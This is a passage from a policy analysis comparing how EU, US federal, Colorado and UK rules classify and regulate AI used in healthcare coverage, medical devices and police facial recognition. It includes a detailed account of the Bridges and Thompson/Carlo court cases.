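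Whether software is classified as high-risk can depend on whether a public body pays for the care. Software that helps a public authority decide whether a patient may receive care is high-risk. So is software that only selects applications for an outside body to examine in depth, even if a case handler decides whether to forward them. Two patients with the same illness, assessed by the same software, could therefore have different protection if one has public insurance and the other private.

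The category of length-of-stay software also depends on its use. The Commission's draft does not count software that estimates healing time to manage hospital beds as emergency triage. If a public payer used the same estimate to cut short a patient's care, the software would be high-risk, because the high-risk list includes reducing and revoking services.

For policing, Annex III lists software that assesses a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim, works as a lie detector, evaluates the reliability of evidence, or profiles people during an investigation. It also lists remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. This category includes police searches of stored CCTV images. Live facial recognition is high-risk when police use it under one of the exceptions to the Act's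 ban.

Small differences in use can change whether the Act treats a product as high-risk. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo only verifies identity, which the Act does not treat as high-risk. If the gate also checks the face against a criminal database, it becomes a remote identification system.

The policing list concerns individuals, so crime maps that score neighbourhoods without profiling anyone fall outside it. Number-plate readers, gunshot detectors and software that spots weapons in video also fall outside it. Software that drafts police reports is probably outside too, because the draft excludes transcription, translation and arranging information from the evidence category, and the software mostly does these things. But it also chooses which facts to include and how to phrase them, which goes further than transcription. It would fall within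 the category if it judged whether a witness's account was consistent or credible.

### Medical devices in the EU

Software can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. According to the European Commission, one of the EU product laws named in Annex I, such as the Medical Devices Regulation, must both cover the product and require an independent body to assess it. Manufacturers can certify most of the lowest-risk medical devices themselves, but software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs outside assessment. A sepsis alert would therefore normally be high-risk on this basis.

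In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term now covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency does not qualify. For example, the definition would cover a feature that controls a scanner's radiation dose but not one that speeds up its billing.

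Triage software for emergency departments can be high-risk by either route. It follows the product route if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment, and otherwise falls under Annex III. The EU's deadline for Annex III is eight months earlier, so a triage tool outside the device rules would have to comply before one that already needs a device certificate.

### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

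Software with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that Article 6(3) allows this in four situations. The software may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for a later assessment. The exemption does not apply to medical devices that are high-risk by the product route.

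According to the European Commission, software that returns incomplete application forms qualifies, but software that ranks documents by their usefulness to the decision-maker does not. Similarly, a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age can qualify, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility cannot, because its answers evaluate the case.

The draft also exempts software that summarises medical reports for someone deciding on healthcare benefits, as long as that person reviews the relevant information in the reports. This exemption is weak because a summary that leaves out why a patient cannot go home may steer the decision as much as a low score would. It depends on busy staff going back to the original reports, and the developer must classify the product before anyone knows whether they will.

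Developers cannot avoid the rule by dividing a product into harmless parts, because the Commission assesses components that together influence a decision as one system. Cohere Health's prior-authorization software, for example, converts faxes and scores requests. If a European public payer used it, the conversion step alone might qualify for the exemption, but the combined product would not.

The exemption also excludes any listed system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting whether someone will reoffend is. Most tools that score individual patients or suspects are therefore excluded. For example, software that estimates a domestic violence victim's risk remains high-risk even if an officer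 treats the score as only one factor.

Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, and must document their reasons before putting the product on the market. They must also register the product in an EU database, which lets outsiders see which products claim the exemption. In 2025, the Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but Parliament and the Council refused, according to the law firm Cooley. They did reduce the information that developers must submit, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm. Authorities can fine a developer that misclassifies a product to avoid the rules.

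### When the EU duties begin

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties for the listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. They gave late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the main reasons. The Act's ban on most police use of live facial recognition has applied since February 2025.

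How the law treats systems already in use is harder to establish, because summaries of it differ. Cooley's table gives August 2, 2030 as the new deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, replacing August 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same 2030 deadline for developers and deployers of "any type of AI system intended for use by public authorities." A police force reading either summary might conclude that it could buy a new system in 2028 and wait two years to comply.

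The legal text does not support that conclusion. The 2030 date appears in Article 111(2), which covers systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk duties begin. The duties apply to these older systems only if their design changes significantly after the start date. The article's next sentence adds that developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 "in any case". Read in context, this is a final deadline for older public-sector systems that have not changed. The date was already in the original Act, and the European Commission quoted it in May, before the amendments passed.

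For example, if a police force has used the same face-search software since 2025 and its design does not change, the developer and the force have until August 2030 to comply. If the developer significantly redesigns it in 2028, the duties apply from that point. If the force buys a product that first reaches the market in March 2028, the duties apply from the start.

The rule is more lenient toward private companies. An insurer's risk-pricing tool that was on the market before December 2027 does not have to meet the high-risk requirements unless its design changes significantly. The grace period covers the type and model, so another insurer could buy an identical copy in 2031 without having to meet those requirements. This spares companies the cost of reworking established products, but it also gives them a reason to leave old software unimproved. The reach of the exemption will depend largely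 on whether authorities treat retraining a model on new data as a significant change.

### The FDA's four criteria and the 2026 guidance

American device law starts from the product and then removes some software that has limited influence. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a decision support function is not a medical device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals.
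2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is an influence test based on the software's design and the developer's intent, so a tool can meet it even if a doctor accepts every suggestion without looking at the reasons.

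In 2022 the FDA interpreted the third criterion to require that software offer the professional a set of options, so a tool that gave one specific recommendation counted as a device. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria.

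Law firms disagree about how much this matters, though some regard it as a real loosening. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool that identified the one suitable antibiotic for a patient with several allergies would have needed FDA clearance unless it also listed worse options. Now it can show only the suitable one.

Other firms see the change as modest. Congress has not changed the four criteria, and the FDA has only said how it intends to use its enforcement powers, a position it could reconsider without new legislation. The developer must also be able to defend the judgement that only one option was appropriate. Software that analyses scans still fails the first criterion, whatever it recommends.

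The FDA's 2026 revision makes a substantial difference for software that applies clear guidelines to a patient's record, but little for image analysis or continuous monitoring. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as an example of a device, and the agency cleared Bayesian Health's continuous sepsis monitor four months after the revision.

The 2026 guidance does not bring coverage software under FDA oversight. The Cures Act separately excludes administrative software from the definition of a device, including tools that process claims, determine eligibility for health benefits or analyse past claims to predict future use of services. A payer's prior-authorization tool will therefore normally fall outside FDA regulation, however much it influences the decision.

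### "High-impact" and "consequential" in American rules

Federal agencies follow a different test when they use AI themselves. The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, allocating care in public insurance and identifying people by matching their faces against a database.

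An agency can rebut the presumption if it documents why a particular use does not meet the definition. This works like the EU exemption, except that the agency using the software decides, instead of the company that built it. The agency usually knows more than the company about how staff treat the output, but it also has more reason to play down the output's influence.

The memorandum covers AI that agencies use or that others use on their behalf, so it appears to apply to the WISeR contractors who review Medicare requests for CMS. It does not apply to city police departments, and it probably does not apply to private Medicare Advantage plans that make their own coverage decisions.

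Colorado applies a similar idea to private companies. Its 2024 AI Act defined a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets certain services, including healthcare and insurance, or on the cost or terms of those services. The Act covered AI that made such a decision or was a substantial factor in it, meaning that the output helped to make the decision and could alter the result. That is a much lower threshold than OMB's "principal basis", since a minor factor can still change the outcome of a close case.

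Colorado's 2024 Act never took effect in its original form. The legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law on automated decision-making technology that applies from January 1, 2027. The new law keeps the concept of a consequential decision, and its coverage depends on whether the technology materially influences that decision. Many published summaries still describe the duties that Colorado dropped, so the 2026 statute is a more reliable source.

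### Five systems under four regimes

The table applies these definitions to five systems. Several entries are inferences, because few of the rules name these products.

| System | EU AI Act | FDA device rules | Federal "high-impact" AI | Colorado "consequential decision" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | High-risk if it is a device that needs independent assessment | Device | Presumed high-impact in a federal hospital | Probably outside, as it guides treatment and does not decide access to care |
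| Prior-authorization tool | High-risk for a public payer; probably outside for a private insurer | Outside, as administrative software | Presumed high-impact when CMS or its contractors use it to allocate care | Inside if it materially influences approval; federal law probably shields Medicare Advantage |
| Length-of-stay predictor | Outside for bed planning; high-risk if a public payer uses it to cut care | Probably outside when a payer uses it to predict use of services | High-impact if it is a principal basis for an agency's decision to end care | Inside if it materially influences coverage; same federal limit |
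| Live facial recognition watchlist | Banned for police in public places, with narrow exceptions that are high-risk | Not a medical product | Presumed high-impact for federal agencies; local police outside | Probably outside, as policing is not a listed service |
| Police report drafter | Probably outside | Not a medical product | High-impact only if the draft is a principal basis for action against someone | Probably outside |

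The status of the sepsis alert and facial recognition is relatively clear because legislators had products like them in mind. The length-of-stay predictor's status is the most uncertain because it is ordinary planning software until someone uses its estimate to end a patient's care. A rule can reliably cover it only by covering that decision.

Most of these definitions do not cover the report drafter, because it produces a document that a prosecutor or judge later reads to make a decision. Utah and California responded by passing laws specifically on AI-written police reports. These laws are precise, but they would not cover the same software if a hospital used it to write the notes on which an insurer bases a denial.

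### When a human formally decides

The European Commission's position is that software intended for one of the EU's listed uses stays on the list even when a person makes the final decision, because a human reviewer does not change what the software is for. Companies and agencies often argue that human review exempts them from a rule, but for the EU's listed uses it matters only as evidence that the software performs a narrow or preparatory task.

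American influence tests are more vulnerable to the argument. If UnitedHealth's account of nH Predict is correct, the tool would fall outside a "principal basis" test. To check such a claim, a regulator needs to know what reviewers do when they see the tool's output.

A regulator could help establish whether a prediction influences reviewers by hiding it from them in some cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers end coverage within a day of the predicted date in 90 of 100 cases when they can see the prediction, and in 50 of 100 similar cases when they can't. The difference of 40 cases would be strong evidence of influence, regardless of what is written in the company's manual. The figure of 90 alone would be much weaker evidence, because a careful reviewer would often agree with an accurate prediction anyway.

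Legislators can avoid much of this dispute by covering any tool whose output reaches the person making the decision, then exempting minor tools by name. The rule would at first cover trivial software, such as a program that sorts files by date, but it would put the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence.

### Disclaimers in the contract

A developer might try to stay outside a rule by forbidding the covered use in its terms of service. Under the AI Act, a product's intended purpose depends on everything the developer tells customers, including instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission considers such a ban insufficient if the developer's presentation of the product promotes the forbidden use.

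A disclaimer keeps software out of the high-risk category only if the developer describes the limit clearly and consistently in all its materials. For example, software would still be high-risk if the company's contract prohibited using it to decide who receives home care, but its website featured a council that had used it to clear its home-care waiting list. The FDA takes a similar approach to medical products and looks at advertising and other statements as well as the label.

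### General-purpose chatbots

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify because customers can use it for almost any task, including reviewing a patient's eligibility for care. If the developer presents it as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the Commission's draft treats the high-risk tasks as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. The chatbot is then high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

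If the developer has properly excluded those tasks, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the developer's duties under Article 25. A public health authority that set up an ordinary chatbot to assess applications for long-term care could therefore become responsible for the testing and documentation that a software company would normally handle.

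The rule is less clear when an employee pastes a single application into a chatbot without the authority's knowledge. The employee has put the chatbot to a listed use, but it is hard to argue that the authority has changed the product's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

OMB's test handles this case more simply because it depends on how the agency uses the output. If the chatbot's answer is a principal basis for refusing someone care, the use is high-impact, whichever product the employee chose. FDA rules are weaker here because they depend largely on the uses the developer intends and promotes. A doctor who asks a general chatbot about a patient does not turn it into a medical device, even if the doctor follows its advice completely.

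## Choosing between a ban, prior approval, binding conditions and guidance

A regulator can ban a system, require approval before it is used, allow its use under binding conditions, or only issue guidance. Stricter options prevent more of the harmful uses but also more of the useful ones. The choice depends largely on whether better software would remove the harm and whether anyone could detect the harm before the system is used.

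### Bans in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act forbids using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction relies solely on profiling or on the person's character traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. For example, they could not use software that marked a man as a likely burglar based only on his age, address and debts, but if his fingerprints were on a broken window, they could use software to help sort the evidence against him.

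The main objection is that even an accurate prediction would expose people to police attention for what others like them have done, so a ban makes sense here. A ban is also simpler to apply than an accuracy requirement, since nobody has to measure error rates.

The word "solely" weakens the ban, because a police force could add a past arrest to the profile and argue that the prediction no longer relied on profiling alone. If a court agreed, the software would count as high-risk, and the force could use it as long as the developer met the Act's testing and documentation duties.

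The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of crime, such as murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

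A force can use an exception only if national law allows it. It must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get permission from a court or an independent administrative authority for a limited time, area and set of people. In an emergency it may switch on the cameras first and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the force must stop at once and delete the data and results.

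These steps shift the burden from the public to the police. Ed Bridges had to sue South Wales Police before a court examined its cameras, whereas a force in the EU normally has to persuade an outside authority before it scans anyone. That authority would probably refuse a typical British deployment, in which officers look for anyone on a list of wanted people, because the Act allows police only to confirm the identity of specifically targeted individuals.

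The Act treats searches of stored video as high-risk rather than banning them. To stop police from avoiding the ban by waiting a few minutes, legislators defined real-time use to include short delays, but they did not say how short. Once the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, police will have to request permission for a search of stored images within 48 hours. But they will not need permission for the first identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence, which is the most common reason to run such a search.

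Any ban prevents good uses along with bad ones. Some people the Met has arrested with the help of live facial recognition would probably still be free under the EU rules, though nobody has measured how many.

Healthcare has few comparable bans on tools. Several American states instead forbid insurers from using software to deny care without a clinician's decision, which restricts one use of the software but keeps it legal.

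### Permission to sell a product

Prior approval suits harms that a developer can find by testing before sale. In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the developer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. If there is no predicate and the risk is low or moderate, the developer can use the De Novo process, and later products can cite its device as their predicate. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

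The advantage of prior approval is that the developer, who has the data, must produce the evidence before patients face the risk. A small hospital may not employ a statistician, so it benefits from a check the FDA has already made.

But equivalence is a modest standard, because a new product can match a predicate that nobody has shown to help patients. The FDA also reviews the product and not the hospital, so a tool that worked well on the developer's test data may do worse at a hospital whose patients are older or sicker. Software also changes after clearance. Since the end of 2022, US law has let developers submit a plan for future changes, and they do not need a new review if they stick to the plan.

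The FDA can demand this evidence only for medical devices, which do not include claims software. A tool that helps an insurer end payment for a patient's nursing care can therefore be sold without FDA review, even though a sepsis alert that a nurse can overrule needs review before sale.

Congress could give CMS a similar power over coverage software, but it shouldn't copy the 510(k) test, which would let an insurer justify a new denial tool by showing that it resembles an old one. A better test would compare the tool's proposed denials with the decisions of independent clinicians who had not seen its output. CMS could exempt software that only approves requests, since approvals rarely harm patients. That would avoid much of the delay that makes prior approval unpopular.

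The EU requires assessment of more kinds of software before sale than the FDA does, but the assessment is often less independent. Developers of most systems on the AI Act's high-risk list check their own products against the requirements. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and most medical devices that inform diagnosis or treatment.

### Permission to run a search

A warrant is also a form of prior approval, but the judge approves one search and does not examine the software. By the end of 2024, fifteen American states had laws or court rulings limiting police use of facial recognition, according to Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025). Laperruque works for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group that favours such limits. Maine, Massachusetts, Montana and Utah required a warrant, probable cause or a court order. Six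 states, including Maryland and Illinois, allowed searches only for serious crimes.

Montana passed the first warrant requirement in 2023. Police there must show probable cause that the unknown person in the image committed, suffered or witnessed a serious crime. There are exceptions for emergencies and for identifying missing or dead people.

Laperruque argues that a warrant requirement burdens honest investigators very little, because a photograph of someone committing a robbery supplies probable cause. One could reply that judges will approve nearly every request, which would make the warrant a formality. But the main benefit may be that police never request some searches, such as one to identify everybody at a protest.

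A warrant offers much less protection against mistaken identity, because the judge decides whether the person in the photograph probably took part in a crime before the software returns a name, which may be someone else's. The Policing Project's *Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology*, a checklist for state lawmakers from a group at New York University's law school, therefore recommends a warrant before the search and another court order before any arrest based on it, except in emergencies.

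Limiting searches to serious crimes means fewer searches, and so fewer innocent people returned as possible matches. But those who are still wrongly matched will be suspected of the most serious crimes, and may spend longer in jail before anyone notices the mistake. The limit is still reasonable, because solving those crimes also brings the greatest benefit, but it cannot replace checks on each match.

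The exceptions can weaken these laws considerably. Montana's rule covers witnesses, so after one assault at a protest, police might seek a warrant to identify dozens of people who were nearby. Utah's law does not require a warrant at airports, courthouses or public schools. It also makes an exception where police have documented a reasonable suspicion that a specific person threatens to commit a violent felony. Laperruque warns that this exception could let police scan whole crowds.

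Expiry dates also matter because they determine what happens if legislators do nothing. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired in January 2023, and by the end of 2024 the legislature had not replaced it, leaving the public without that protection. The Policing Project recommends giving police permission to run a limited pilot and having that permission expire unless the body that granted it votes to renew it, so inaction would end police use of the technology.

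### Impact assessments and purchasing terms

Binding conditions let deployers use a system without prior approval if they meet certain duties. Article 27 of the AI Act will require some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system on the Act's high-risk list. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance, among others.

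The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain how people will supervise the system and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It then sends the results to the national supervisory authority.

Article 27 applies to the listed uses but not to regulated products. A public hospital would have to assess emergency triage software that is high-risk only because of its use, but not a sepsis alert that is high-risk because it is a medical device, even though both affect which patient a doctor sees first.

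An impact assessment costs far less than product approval, and it can catch problems that depend on local conditions, such as a ward with too few nurses to respond to alerts. It also leaves a written record that a court can use. But the deployer judges its own plan, and nobody has to approve the result.

A required impact assessment can rest on a wrong premise. South Wales Police completed a data protection impact assessment for its facial recognition cameras, as British law required, but wrote it on the assumption that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy. The assessment was found deficient for that reason only after a lawsuit, Bridges, reached the Court of Appeal.

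American federal agencies have a similar duty under OMB's memorandum M-25-21. They must test high-impact AI and assess its effects before using it, and must stop using a system that does not comply, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements. Under either set of rules, a deployer would find it harder to treat the assessment as paperwork if it had to state in advance which findings would make it abandon the software.

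States can also impose conditions through purchasing terms. The Policing Project recommends that states let police buy facial recognition software only from developers that can show high accuracy across demographic groups in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The contract would also require developers to give independent experts enough documentation to assess the system, make the software record every search, specify the image quality it needs, and provide training and updates.

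A government can write conditions on AI systems into its purchase contracts without creating a regulator, and it has the most influence before it signs. Developers who want the contract will often accept conditions that a legislature would take years to impose. But usually only the buyer can enforce the terms. A police force that is content with its software has little reason to sue the supplier, and a person it wrongly arrests usually can't enforce the contract because they are not a party to it.

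Purchasing terms are less useful in health insurance, where the company using a tool may also own its developer. UnitedHealth Group owns the developer of nH Predict, so no independent buyer negotiates over the tool. However, CMS pays Medicare Advantage plans to provide coverage, and it could write conditions on coverage software into its contracts with them.

Conditions can also come from a lawsuit. Robert Williams, the first person known to have been wrongly arrested and jailed because of a facial recognition error, sued Detroit with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. In 2024 the city's police accepted a settlement that requires officer training and restricts how they use matches. These conditions are stricter than most state laws, according to Laperruque, but they apply only in Detroit.

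### Guidance and self-written policies

Guidance has no direct legal force, though people often follow it as if it did. FDA guidance gives the agency's current interpretation of the law, and a developer may take a different approach if it can show that this satisfies the statute. Most developers would rather not, because the FDA also decides which companies to take enforcement action against. Agencies can write and change guidance quickly, as the FDA did in January 2026 when it revised its guidance on single recommendations.

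In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, also published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They recommended that hospitals set up a governance structure for AI, protect patient data, monitor how tools perform, and report safety problems confidentially.

The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation. The Joint Commission could change that by adding the recommendations to its accreditation standards. Medicare accepts accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions for payment, so most hospitals would then have a strong financial reason to comply.

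Policies that an organisation writes for itself are weaker still, because it also interprets and amends them. Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that finds people who are in the UK unlawfully, has its own policy on live facial recognition. According to Biometric Update's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*, the policy covers watchlists, locations and match thresholds, and allows deployments at transport hubs and events as well as at the border. Staff must assess whether each watchlist is necessary and proportionate.

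Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports that the policy may put people on watchlists for overstaying a visa, which can be a civil rather than a criminal matter. Immigration Enforcement names the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner as one of its external overseers. The commissioner, William Webster, told the investigative newsroom Liberty Investigates that nobody had consulted him and that immigration use was outside his remit. If he is right, he cannot provide the oversight that Immigration Enforcement attributes to him.

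### England and Wales after Bridges

Police in England and Wales have used live facial recognition under their general powers and their own policies (Ball, *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, 2026). Two court cases have tested whether these provide a sufficient legal basis.

The courts in Bridges held that live facial recognition interferes with the right to private life because the software measures every face that passes, even if it deletes the result immediately. The European Convention on Human Rights requires such interference to be "in accordance with the law", which means that published rules must limit officers' discretion clearly enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Those rules can come from a police force instead of Parliament. South Wales Police lost because its rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where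 to use the technology.

Bridges's lawyers had argued that police should need reason to think that wanted people might be near the cameras, and that watchlists should contain only serious criminals at large. According to the later London judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), neither court considered those limits necessary. A force could therefore comply with the ruling by stating clearly whom it would look for and where, even if its criteria were broad.

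### Shaun Thompson's stop

The London case began on February 23, 2024, when police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner, as he was leaving London Bridge station. He was coming from a volunteer shift with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. Live facial recognition had matched him to his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

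The officers doubted that he was the man on the watchlist, but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He has said that his bank cards and passport did not convince them at first. They let him go after about 30 minutes, according to Ball.

The software's mistake is understandable because brothers often look alike, but it is harder to defend the officers, who kept treating Thompson as a suspect after they had begun to doubt the match. Stricter rules on camera locations would not have prevented that.

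Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the Met in May 2024. In September the Met adopted a new policy, which Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over* presents as a result of the legal action. The policy removed broad watchlist categories that had covered victims, associates of listed people and people at risk of harm. But Holgate and Farbey noted that the Met had decided on March 14 to review its policy, ten weeks before the claim. The lawsuit therefore did not start the review, though it may have influenced the changes.

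The Met also paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants withdrew their challenge to the old policy. The court therefore never ruled on whether his stop was lawful. The remaining challenge was to the new policy, which was not in force when the officers stopped him.

### What the High Court decided

According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the Met's new policy allows live facial recognition at crime hotspots and places where missing people are likely to be, to protect major events and important infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a location. It also limits who can be on a watchlist and requires senior authorisation and a proportionality assessment for every deployment.

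Thompson and Carlo accepted that the police had the power to use the technology but argued that the hotspot rules let officers choose almost any busy part of London. On April 21, 2026, the High Court rejected their claim. It ruled that a broad power is lawful if clear rules prevent officers from using it on a whim, and that the Met's policy contained such rules.

The Met defines hotspots precisely. It divides London into small hexagons and scores each one using three years of crime data. Those in the top 25 percent for the local command area count as hotspots, according to Inforrm, a blog on media and information law. Officers can also take account of "operational experience", which the court read as the Met's collective knowledge rather than one officer's hunch.

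But a clear rule can still be permissive. Because the cut-off is relative, about a quarter of the hexagons in each area will always qualify. If crime fell by half across London, there would be about as many hotspots as before. The court had to decide whether the public could foresee how the Met would use its power, and a published formula satisfies that test even if it sets no minimum level of crime.

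### What the High Court left undecided

The most important gap is that the claimants did not ask the court whether scanning large numbers of people was proportionate. Big Brother Watch says 4.2 million faces were scanned in London in a year. The Met made 962 arrests in the 12 months to September 2025, a slightly different period, so it scanned very roughly 4,400 faces for each arrest. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the crimes were, how many people officers stopped by mistake, and whether ordinary police work would have found the same suspects.

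The court also did not settle whether the policy discriminates. The claimants suggested that the Met might send cameras disproportionately to areas with large ethnic minority populations, but the judges found this point "faintly asserted". According to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*, they accepted that a challenge with proper evidence might succeed. The claimants did not rely on the equality duty that had helped Bridges win.

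The judges also did not decide whether the Met follows its policy. The claimants pointed to two watchlists of identical size as a sign that the Met had reused one list at different locations. The court accepted that this may have happened, but treated it as a question about how the Met applied the policy, which was outside the case.

The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon, because that would have meant speculating about future use. Fixed cameras could scan the same residents every day, which interferes with privacy more than a van that visits a street for a few hours. A court could therefore reasonably demand tighter rules for permanent cameras.

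Thompson said on the day of the judgment that he would appeal, according to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment*, and the group began raising money for the case. An appeal would mainly concern whether the rules are clear enough. A ruling on proportionality or discrimination will probably require a new case, with evidence from actual deployments.

### The government's plan and its critics

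The government argues for a new facial recognition law mainly on grounds of consistency. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told a House of Lords committee that the 43 police forces in England and Wales need common rules, and about 18 of them use the technology in some form, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. The Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework* adds that the current patchwork of rules may leave police without the confidence to use it.

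Under the Home Office plan published on November 4, 2026, a statute would require police use of facial recognition to be intelligence-led and proportionate. A code of practice would set detailed standards for every force. The new oversight body could, "in extreme cases", ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using the technology. The statute would also cover other public bodies, and a separate code would cover private companies such as shops.

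After the High Court ruling, the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, warned that "clumsy regulations" could stifle live facial recognition early in its development, as Clarke reported in *Pair lose High Court challenge against Met use of Live Facial Recognition*. This is a real risk if Parliament writes technical details into a statute that takes years to amend.

Big Brother Watch makes the opposite objection, that codes of practice offer "little legal accountability if breached". Existing British codes partly support this. Police must have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, but breaking it does not by itself make anyone liable in court. The codes on police searches and questioning have more effect, because a judge can exclude evidence that officers obtained in breach of them. That sanction protects defendants at trial, so it would not have helped Thompson, whom the police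 never charged.

A code would be more effective if the people it protects could enforce it. The Policing Project recommends that American states let anyone injured by a violation sue for damages, in addition to letting the state attorney general seek an injunction. The British government has announced plans for injunctions but has not promised a right to damages. An injunction in extreme cases might restrain a police force that ignores the rules completely, but it would probably not deal with a single bad stop.

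Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has questions about the plan beyond the new body's powers and resources. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks which safeguards will be in the statute and which only in the code, how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and who will decide whether a technology works well enough to use. He had also seen police forces use live facial recognition in different ways, which supports the government's argument for national standards.

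How the statute defines "intelligence-led" may matter most. The Home Office says police would use the technology only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area", which is almost always true in a large city. Suppose a watchlist contained 5,000 (an invented figure) of London's roughly nine million residents. If they moved around like everyone else, a camera that scanned 20,000 residents on an ordinary day would scan about 11 of them, even if police had no intelligence about where they were.

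Twelve rights groups want a much stricter test. According to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, police would have to explain in detail why they believe the particular person they seek will be at the location, and show that they had tried other ways of finding that person. A judge or an independent authority would approve each deployment. Live use would be lawful only for threats to life, serious crimes, and searches for missing people or victims of kidnapping or trafficking. This is close to the EU's approach, which the civil liberties organisation Liberty, one of the twelve, cited as its model in its response to the government's consultation.

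The government has rejected one part of this. According to Biometric Update, it would weigh the seriousness of the crime against the scale of the deployment and the effect on people's rights, rather than use seriousness as the only test. That would let police look for shoplifters as well as murderers if the deployment were small enough. This is defensible, but it depends on someone outside the force checking the balance, and the government has not said that anyone outside will approve deployments in advance.

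Parliament could meet Rowley's concern and much of Big Brother Watch's by dividing the rules between the statute and the code. The statute would set who can be on a watchlist, what grounds police need for choosing a location, who approves a deployment, and what remedy a wrongly stopped person has. The code would cover matters that change with the technology, such as testing methods and image quality.

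On November 17, 2026, Webster was still waiting for the government to introduce its Police Reform Bill in Parliament. Until the law changes, each force's own policy remains the main specific limit on its cameras. The Home Office plans to increase the number of live facial recognition vans from 10 to 50 and make them available to every force in England and Wales.

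## Setting accuracy tests and alert thresholds

A rule that lets hospitals or police use a system under certain conditions must specify how many mistakes are acceptable. The simplest standard, a minimum accuracy such as classifying 95 percent of cases correctly, fails when the software looks for something rare, because a useless program can pass. If 2 percent of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, a program that never raises an alert still classifies 98 percent of patients correctly.

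### Why one accuracy figure cannot support a rule

Testers usually split accuracy into two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone, so a specificity of 90 percent means a false positive rate of 10 percent. A nurse who wants to know how likely an alert is to be right needs a third measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on both rates and on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among the people the system checks.

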